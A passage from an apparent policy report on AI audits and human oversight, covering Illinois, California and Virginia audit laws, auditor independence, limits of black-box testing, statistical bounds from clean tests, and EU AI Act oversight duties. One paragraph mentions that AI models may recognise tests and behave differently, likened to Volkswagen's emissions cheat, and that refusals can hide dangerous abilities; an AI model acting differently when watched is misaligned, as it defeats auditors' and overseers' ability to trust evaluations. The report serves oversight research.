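- write, publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including danger thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and its internal use of models
- review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days
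- publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model
- send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

This is mainly an adherence audit. The Act defines catastrophic risk partly in numbers, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities count as dangerous and chooses what to do when a model reaches them. One developer might promise to withhold any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, while another might promise only to consider additional safeguards for such a model. If both keep their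 promises, an auditor can report that both have complied.

The rest of the report could be more informative than that verdict. The auditor must explain any material deviation, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to implement the framework. An auditor could report, for example, that a developer has every required document but its safety manager has never been able to delay a release. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

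Several terms that guide auditors' work are unsettled. The Act does not define "substantially complied", and it directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are an established body of rules. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so two competent auditors could examine the same developer, give different weight to the same missed deadline and reach opposite conclusions.

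Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must normally describe and justify what it removed. The officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act permits redactions in that version too. They may have to decide whether to act on a critical finding without seeing all the evidence behind it.

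Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a much smaller share. The audit is not a condition of releasing a model. Its main effect may come from publication, since investors, customers and journalists can read whether a developer broke its own rules.

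### California's registry and Virginia's study

California has created a framework for third-party AI auditors but does not yet require any company to hire one. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026 and linked them to concerns raised by "recent incidents".

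Under the registry law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This restriction is narrower than some descriptions suggest. The CV vendor could still hire an unregistered firm to test its tool against the vendor's own idea of fairness, as long as the work did not assess controls that California law requires.

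To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies. It does not have to pass an examination, and the state must say prominently that registration is not an endorsement. The auditor has to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where none exist, the registry will not show whether auditors judge by the same criterion.

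AB 1405 is stricter about the audit report, which must state what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access. That would prevent an auditor from giving a developer a clean report without mentioning that the developer had refused to hand over its test results. However, the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Accountants licensed in California can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their profession's standards instead.

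SB 813 covers "independent verification organisations", auditors whom the state designates as having expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish criteria for designating them by 1 January 2028. It must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organisations must then report annually on their standards, methods and funding sources.

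An earlier draft, as described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a commission to write two sets of standards for auditors to apply, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety. The enacted law has no such commission. It leaves the agency to decide who is qualified to assess AI systems, and does not specify how safe a system must be.

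SB 813 explicitly makes audits voluntary, but it gives companies a reason to want one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company could use a careful audit as evidence that it behaved responsibly, and the injured person could still argue that the audit missed the danger. A law that made a clean audit a complete defence would give companies a much stronger incentive to look for lenient auditors.

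Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study. The text in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to assess whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible, including whether measurable indicators of risk exist, how anyone currently checks that safeguards work, and what the framework would cost. The Transparency Coalition presents the bill as a step towards licensing auditors, but the commission has to examine licensing only if it recommends a framework. The report is due by 1 November 2026, and the legislature provided $25,000 for the work, as its *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) shows.

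### Can a mandate create a profession?

Critics object that legislators are acting before the auditing profession and its standards exist. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, presents the complaint that the Illinois statute requires an audit while describing "a profession that does not exist". The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 on similar grounds. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, the Chamber's representative called a draft of the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without such standards would create distrust.

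People who want more auditing describe much the same gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls the field fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the British government's technology department, lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's main challenges. The timetable in the United States makes the problem worse. Illinois's audits begin on the date by which California must publish its criteria for expert auditors, and California's registry may open a year after that.

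Supporters reply that auditors and standards will not appear until somebody has to buy audits. Few people train for a profession without clients, and standards bodies learn which rules they need by seeing where audits go wrong. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), regards the California laws as a first step in building the infrastructure for later audit requirements. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, also treats California's frontier law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and adds that the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

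The history of financial auditing partly supports this reply, with rules twice following both a mandate and a scandal. The United States made audits compulsory for companies selling securities to the public in the 1930s, but the American accountants' institute issued its first formal statement on auditing procedure only in 1939, after a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, whose auditors had not checked that its inventory existed. Congress created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies in 2002, after Enron.

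But accountants already had state licences, a common method of bookkeeping and decades of practice before the mandate. They could check many claims against evidence outside the company's books, such as a bank balance or the stock in a warehouse. An auditor of a frontier developer has no comparable way to check whether a danger threshold is set at the right level. New York City's hiring law also suggests that demand for audits is more likely to produce auditors than good audits, since the state's own auditors found many potential problems in the audits employers had published.

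Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the profession has to grow quickly and that speed could turn audits into a box-ticking exercise. They recommend accrediting auditors at several levels of competence and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, like the board set up to oversee auditors after the Enron scandal. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have relevant experience and a stake in the demand for audits. Illinois's audit provisions include none of these controls, although the state's emergency management agency must recommend any changes to the law in annual reports starting in 2029.

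The EU already requires audits on a large scale, although the criteria are not settled. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and unless it is positive, the platform must explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. The first reports appeared in late 2024, many of them from the large accounting firms, so auditors did emerge to meet the demand. Yet these firms have to judge whether a platform's measures against risks to elections, children or fundamental rights are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", a standard worded much like those in the AI Act.

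Under the law, auditors' opinions are not final. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, for a deceptive verification badge, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data. It had opened the investigation two years earlier, before any of the audit reports existed. The audits may help the Commission decide what to investigate, but this case did not depend on them.

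The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It sets out eight conditions for effective assessment and cites the narrow scope of New York City's hiring law as an example of poor design. Its companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that even experts find it hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to. More demand for assessment may lead to better tests, but a statutory deadline cannot guarantee them.

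### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence about auditor independence comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many factories had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a randomised trial with the regulator.

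Researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. For two years, 240 factories kept the existing audit system and 233 had auditors who worked under new rules. The researchers assigned these auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors with more accurate readings also earned more. Independent teams took their own readings in both groups to measure how much the factories actually polluted.

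Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent readings showed that 59% did. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit, which suggests they were not honest mistakes. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Factories responded to the more truthful audits by cutting pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

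Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system gave ordinary firms a reason to lie, and that removing a few dishonest firms would not have solved the problem.

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who repeats the auditor's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Nobody routinely |
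| Gujarat, trial | Random assignment | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Engineers, for a random sample |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | The audit provisions require nobody to |
| California AB 1405 | Usually the company | Usually the company, at a reasonable rate | Nobody routinely, but the state can investigate complaints |

Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. These rules would stop the crudest forms of influence, but a dissatisfied developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Few developers meet the Illinois thresholds, so a new audit firm might earn most of its income from one of them, which would give that client unusual power over the firm. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose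 AI* notes that many assessors are small and therefore vulnerable to this kind of dependence.

Job offers can have the same effect as fees. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It still requires former employees to wait 12 months before auditing work they were responsible for. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions, public disclosure of financial ties, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor.

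There are two reasons to doubt that the trial's lesson transfers fully to AI audits. The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so legislators who copied only one of them could not expect the full effect. Pollution also has a numerical limit, and an engineer with the right instrument can find out whether an auditor lied. Rerunning the tests on the CV tool could expose invented shortlisting rates, but it could not show that an auditor had been too generous in calling those rates "appropriate". Better incentives make auditors more honest about what they measure, but auditors would still lack a criterion for judging which rates are appropriate.

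### What the auditor can see

An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs has "black-box" access. Such an auditor can learn a lot about the CV tool, but answering some questions requires records, people or parts of the system that only the companies can provide.

| Question | What outputs alone can show | What internal material adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does a career break lower an applicant's rank? | The size of the effect, from pairs of CVs that differ only in the break | Which input or training data probably caused it |
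| Had the tool already seen the test CVs during training? | At most a suspicion | A comparison of the two datasets |
| Did the vendor discover a fault and leave it out of the file? | Nothing | Test records, emails and interviews with engineers |
| Do recruiters ever depart from the ranking? | Nothing | The employer's logs |
| Do employers use the same version that the auditor tested? | Only whether the two behave alike on the test CVs | Version records and settings |

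In comments to California's AI working group, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) cites *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) for the argument that rigorous audits need information about training and deployment. Auditors with access to a model's parameters can also search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, or retrain it slightly to see whether it has a dangerous ability that its refusals usually hide. They still cannot read a model's reasoning as they would read a set of accounts, and much of the benefit of greater access comes from ordinary documents and interviews.

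Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing partly by "deep, secure access to non-public information", and propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how much the auditors took on trust. The first level is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second level, auditors see more confidential material and consider risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

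By this scale, even a good audit in 2028 will probably depend partly on the developer's honesty. The Illinois Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions matter because a stolen model or a detailed account of its weaknesses could cause the harm that the audit is meant to prevent, but they also make it harder for an auditor to prove later what a document contained. The audit provisions do not specify who decides disputes over what is "reasonably necessary".

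Auditors also need continuing access, because a developer may change a model, its instructions or its filters days after they leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each audit state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. Automated checks could cover the parts that change quickly, while auditors return after a major release or a serious incident. Illinois requires an audit only once a year, so the latest report may describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

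### What a clean test can prove

Even an honest auditor with full access can test only a sample of what a system will do. Suppose an auditor defines a failure as rejecting a clearly qualified applicant, gives the CV tool *n* test applications and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent of one another, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

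The highest failure rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving it for small *p* gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is therefore about 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000. If employers use the tool for a million decisions, the result is still compatible with about 1,000 wrongly rejected applicants. The real number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean tests.

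| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is weaker for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 test applicants had taken a career break, finding no failures among them would rule out only failure rates above about 5% for such applicants. An auditor who reported just the overall figure could make the tool look 50 times safer for this group than the evidence warrants.

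The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Changing the names on 30 template CVs does not produce 3,000 independent cases, however many files result. For frontier models, the most serious failures may come from people who search for a weakness. A random sample of ordinary requests gives almost no information about how long a determined attacker would need to find one.

A system can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and pollute less until it was over. Researchers found the discrepancy when they measured the cars' emissions on the road. AI models may also suspect that they are being tested, a difficulty the UK AI Security Institute raises in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

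Auditors can reduce this problem as the emissions researchers did, by comparing test results with behaviour in ordinary use. For the CV tool, that means taking a random sample of real applications from the employer's logs and asking experienced recruiters to judge them without seeing the tool's scores. The auditor has to take the sample before the employer deletes the logs, which the EU Act allows after six months.

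## What the law means by human oversight

A CV-ranking tool may score thousands of applicants between audits. Human oversight brings a person closer to individual outputs than an audit does. Laws use this and similar terms for several jobs, and some of their wording lets a deployer comply by appointing somebody who does very little.

### Four forms of oversight

The forms differ mainly in what happens if the overseer does nothing.

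| Overseer | Example with the CV tool | If the overseer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | A recruiter must confirm each rejection before it goes out | No rejection goes out |
| Monitor | The tool sends rejections itself while a recruiter watches and can stop them | The rejection goes out |
| Appeal reviewer | A recruiter looks again when a rejected applicant complains | The rejection stands |
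| Institution | The employer's board decides whether to use the tool at all | The tool stays out of use, if the rules require approval first |

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare the approver to a gate and the monitor to a switch. The vendor could turn a recruiter from an approver into a monitor by changing one setting, so that rejections go out after 24 hours unless the recruiter objects. The recruiter's screen might look the same, but ignoring it would now let every rejection through instead of holding them all up.

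An approver who clicks "approve" on every file provides no oversight. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is prepared for the role and able to intervene to "substantially reduce AI-induced risks", though they accept that it is hard to say how much reduction is enough. They also see a conflict when one person both runs a process and oversees it. If an employer cannot spare a second recruiter, they suggest that someone elsewhere in the organisation review patterns across many decisions.

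Oversight can also come too late. A monitor who reads the logs once a week can improve next week's rankings but cannot help an applicant the employer has already rejected. With AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, even a person watching live may be too slow. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people can oversee agents partly by setting limits in advance, and that this is compatible with the EU AI Act. For example, an employer might let a recruitment agent arrange interviews but bar it from sending rejections. The paper leaves open whether the provider or the deployer would be responsible for such limits.

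Only an institution can conclude that a system is unacceptable even with human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) proposes that public agencies justify each algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's plan. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

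The EU AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services and some banks and insurers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how they will carry out human oversight and notify the authority of the results, but they do not need its approval. A private company using such a system to hire office staff does not normally have to do this. But any deployer must suspend use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

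### "Solely", "discretion" and "meaningful"

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts about human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by the principle each one emphasised. Many of the texts also apply to private companies. The survey predates the final EU AI Act but includes the 2021 proposal. The last column of the table below shows how each approach applies to the CV tool.

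| Key word | Documents | The least an employer could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely" | 20, all laws or bills | Have a recruiter click to confirm the tool's rejections |
| "Discretion" | 14: one law, three guidance documents and ten texts about American risk-assessment tools | Write in the staff manual that recruiters may depart from the ranking |
| "Meaningful" | 7: two laws or bills and five guidance documents | Give a recruiter some training, an explanation of the tool and permission to override it |

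The best-known law of the first kind is the GDPR. Its Article 22, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation that makes such a decision under a contract or with consent must let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. It normally cannot base the decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

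Read literally, "solely" lets an employer escape all this if a recruiter confirms 200 rejections with one click. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidance quoted by Green, writing that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The British regulator similarly wrote that a decision still falls under Article 22 if somebody has merely "rubber-stamped" it. The UK has since put this into legislation. Its new Article 22A, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Automated processing and significant decisions*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A single click is now unlikely to be enough, but it is still unclear what counts as "meaningful".

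Twelve of the laws in this group explicitly let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision. Green objects that this relies on requests from people who have already been harmed and may not know that they can ask. In hiring, the employer may also have filled the post before anyone reviews the complaint.

Texts that emphasise discretion protect the reviewer's freedom to disagree but don't require anyone to use it. The organisation behind the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that advises American judges on releasing defendants before trial, stresses that judges are "not required to follow" it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from another tool, COMPAS, when sentencing, if they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular,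 since a score that may never change a sentence serves no purpose.

None of the texts that call for "meaningful" oversight defines it precisely. Green finds three common elements: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information without depending on its advice. Under some guidance, decisions should also count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. The rate of agreement is easy to measure but hard to interpret. A recruiter who accepts 99% of a hiring tool's recommendations may be careless, or the recommendations may be good. Another recruiter could reverse every tenth recommendation at random and look much more independent.

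### Article 14, ability by ability

Article 14 of the EU Act is more specific. It requires providers to supply a high-risk system in such a way that its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) calls this a capability standard because it requires a person to be able to override the system, not merely to be present.

The overseer must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor it for anomalies. A recruiter who knows that the CV tool is still biased against career breaks can recheck the CVs that include them, but one who has read only that the tool "may make mistakes" does not know which CVs to recheck. The Act does not specify how detailed the warning must be.

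The Act requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They warn that providers may treat the provision as a duty to notify, which they could meet with a sentence on the login page. In their view, because the Act requires oversight to be effective, the measures must actually reduce the bias. They also note the opposite danger, that warnings make people distrust good advice. The Act does not mention that tendency.

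Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 72 from the CV tool could mean that the applicant meets 72% of the listed requirements or outranks 72% of the other applicants. In a weak field, a recruiter who mistook the second meaning for the first might interview someone unqualified. The vendor can prevent this mistake with a clear label, but explaining why one applicant scored 72 and another 65 may be much harder.

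The power to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation" is easier to build and inspect. The vendor can add a button that moves an applicant up the list, but the design around the button affects how often recruiters use it. If accepting the ranking takes one click and changing it takes a six-question form, tired recruiters will probably change fewer rankings.

Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". A safe state is fairly easy to define for a robot arm but harder for the CV tool. If a recruiter stops the tool halfway through a batch, only some applicants will have scores, and using those scores could treat scored and unscored applicants differently. The vendor would have to decide what a safe state is for a ranking, perhaps by having the tool discard the whole batch.

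Baum and Laux interpret Article 14 as requiring a monitor, but think the wording of GDPR Article 22 points to an approver. The monitor interpretation fits most of Article 14, but not its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before a deployer acts on it, which makes them approvers. This rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

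### How provider and deployer share the duty

Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, appoint overseers with competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support", according to the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke. Deployers are otherwise free to organise their own staff and resources.

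This division does not match the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, working conditions and much of the training. The duty to make overseers aware of the bias appears only among the provider's obligations. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that Article 26 also places this duty on deployers for the causes deployers control, but the article does not mention the bias.

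The vendor's instructions can narrow the gap or widen it. Suppose the CV vendor writes that recruiters must open the CV of every applicant the tool recommends rejecting, and must not review more than 30 an hour. An employer that ignored this would be in breach, and its logs could show the breach. If the vendor writes only that "a trained recruiter should review the results", the employer can comply by having a trained recruiter glance at them. When a poor review leads to an unfair rejection, the vendor can blame the employer's staffing, and the employer can blame the vendor's instructions. Vendors also have a commercial reason to prefer the vague instruction, because employers buy these tools to save time.

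### When a clinician must review the refusal

Several American states have been more specific about who reviews an AI system's output, in laws covering health insurers that use AI to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven enacted that year. Holland & Knight (2026) found that the state laws it reviewed commonly bar insurers from relying on AI as the "sole basis" for denying care.

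That phrase has the same weakness as "solely" in the GDPR, but some of the laws add conditions that are easier to check. In Washington, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may refuse a request for treatment on medical grounds, and they must evaluate the patient's clinical history, as PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports. Iowa lets AI carry out the initial review, but only a qualified reviewer or a clinical peer may refuse a request, according to the National Law Review. In Indiana, an insurer may not use software alone to "downcode" a claim (reclassify it so that it pays less) on medical grounds unless an employee or contractor has first reviewed the patient's medical record (Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions*).

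An inspector can look up a reviewer's licence and can often see from a log whether somebody opened a record. Neither shows that the reviewer thought about the case, because a licensed physician can still sign refusals too quickly to have considered them. Maryland also checks results by requiring insurers to report their refusals every quarter, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*.

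Texas has a stricter rule, which bans using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", as quoted by the American Medical Association. Under this rule, a quick signature does not help the insurer if the software made part of the decision. But Texas still allows AI for administrative support, so when software sorts requests into "routine" and "doubtful" before a doctor sees them, insurers must decide whether it has partly made the refusals that follow.

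Most of these rules apply to refusals and leave insurers freer to automate approvals. This works in insurance because approving one patient's scan does not normally prevent another patient from having one. It would work less well in hiring, because if the CV tool automatically chose ten applicants for ten interviews, it would in effect reject everyone else, even if a recruiter later confirmed each rejection.

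### Three doubtful reviewers

Suppose an employer in the EU receives 400 applications and its CV-screening tool recommends rejecting 350 of them. A recruiter reviews those 350 under one of three conditions. In the first, the recruiter has four seconds per file, or just over 23 minutes in total. In the second, the recruiter has plenty of time but cannot change a recommendation. In the third, the recruiter has both time and authority but sees only each applicant's score.

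| Requirement | Four seconds per file | No authority | Only the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision is not "solely" automated, read literally | Met | Doubtful | Met |
| The reviewer has discretion | Met | Not met | Met |
| Involvement is "meaningful" | Probably not met | Not met | Probably not met |
| Article 14, for the vendor | Probably met if the tool permits longer reviews | Probably met if the tool has a working override | Doubtful if the tool cannot show the CV |
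| Article 26, for the employer | Unclear | Not met | Probably not met if the employer withheld the CVs |

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective overseers need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. We can use these conditions to identify what is missing in each case.

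The hurried recruiter has the power to intervene but usually knows too little to use it. The Act sets no minimum review time, so an authority would have to argue that four seconds makes oversight ineffective or deprives the recruiter of "necessary support". That argument might well succeed. A general minimum time would be easy to enforce but would fit many files badly, because four seconds may be enough to see that an applicant for a driving job has no licence, while two minutes may be too short to compare foreign qualifications.

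Article 26 directly covers the recruiter who has no authority to change the outcome. The case is harder if the recruiter can override the tool, but only with written reasons and a manager's approval. Green says researchers should evaluate a similar rule in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a screening algorithm, because it might improve overrides. Such a rule could prevent careless overrides or discourage justified ones, depending on how often the manager refuses.

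A recruiter who sees only the score can reject a recommendation but has no independent reason to do so. Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight requires a judgement at least partly independent of the system. Rules like Indiana's address this by requiring the reviewer to look at the original record. With the version of the CV tool that writes a three-sentence summary, the recruiter would need access to the full CV, and the employer would need evidence that recruiters open it.

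### Checklists and performance tests

Even if everyone agreed on what effective oversight was, a company would still have to prove that it had achieved it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments with overseers. Their short position paper analyses the problem but does not test checklists or experiments.

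A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had adequate training, has learned about automation bias and has a stop button. An auditor can check these items in an afternoon by looking at certificates and screens, but all three could be true of the recruiter with four seconds per file. Adding items on working hours, skills or time per file would help, but Langer and colleagues point out that such a list has no natural end. Some items also leave open what evidence the assessor needs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which translates the Act's requirements into items for assessors, includes an item on whether operators "are able to supervise" the system. An assessor can answer "yes" after reading a job description or after watching people work, and the answer means something very different in each case.

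In a performance test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice and correct faulty outputs. Suppose the vendor gives a recruiter 200 files, each with the system's recommendation to shortlist or reject. Experts have already established that 20 of the recommendations are wrong. The results below are invented.

| | Tool wrong (20 files) | Tool right (180 files) |
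|---|---|---|
| Recruiter overrides | 12 | 18 |
| Recruiter accepts | 8 | 162 |

The recruiter caught 60% of the errors, which might look good in a technical file. But 8 errors remained and the recruiter added 18 new ones, so the total rose from 20 to 26. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the recruiter overrides, and *f* the share of right outputs that the recruiter overrides. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

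*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

With *e* at 10% and *d* at 60%, the recruiter improves on the tool only if they wrongly override fewer than about 6.7% of its correct outputs. An overseer has to be more accurate to improve on a better tool. If the vendor reduces the share of wrong outputs to 1%, the limit falls to about 0.6%.

Counting errors still does not establish a standard for adequate oversight, because different errors affect different people. If all 12 successful overrides gave interviews to qualified applicants the system had rejected, and all 18 mistaken ones gave interviews to unqualified applicants, the applicants might welcome the result, while the employer would pay for 18 wasted interviews. The Act names only over-reliance, which Laux and Ruschemeier suggest may reflect a choice to tolerate some human mistakes in order to keep decisions with people, but it does not specify how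 many mistakes are acceptable.

The test also depends on experts agreeing about which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a provider that uses the four-fifths rule to measure fairness. If an employer invites four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the rule's 80% threshold. One more invitation to a woman would have removed the gap. An overseer could reasonably consider the original selection fair, and must also consider EU discrimination law, which does not simply adopt the provider's threshold. If the overseer leaves the shortlist unchanged, the test cannot show whether that was a failure of oversight or a different view of fairness.

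Performance tests are also expensive. If a recruiter catches 12 of 20 faulty files, the 95% confidence interval for the recruiter's true detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%. Narrowing that range requires many more files, and the result for one recruiter may not hold for another. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often a company should repeat the test, for example after an update or a change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing performance when the checklist answers are not clear enough. This would spare small companies some of the cost, but someone must still decide whether an answer is clear enough.

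Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always justify its own afterwards as the best possible. Article 9 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to test high-risk systems for compliance with the Act's requirements, using "prior defined" metrics and thresholds appropriate to the intended purpose. Human oversight is one of those requirements, so an authority could argue that the CV vendor must set a pass mark for it before testing. The vendor would still choose the mark, but lowering it after seeing the results would leave evidence of the change.

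Records from daily use can help but seldom prove much alone. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will probably rely on expert witnesses, who could check time stamps for signs of inattention. The experts could learn little about bias from one accepted recommendation, so they would need a series of decisions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the duty to keep records without showing that effective oversight was possible. If the CV tool's log shows only that a recruiter clicked "confirm" at 10:42, an investigator cannot tell whether the CV was on the screen.

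Employers could also test their reviewers during ordinary work. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage and recording whether the screeners notice. An employer could mix a few invented CVs with misleading scores in with the real ones and count how many of those scores its recruiters correct. Such a test would catch a recruiter who approves everything and measure performance under the real workload. The employer and the authority would still have to agree on how many misses are acceptable.

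## Whether human overseers catch errors

Most evidence on how well overseers catch errors comes from experiments in medicine and hiring. The results vary widely, partly because the same reviewer can improve a poor system's output and worsen a good one's.

### How review can add errors

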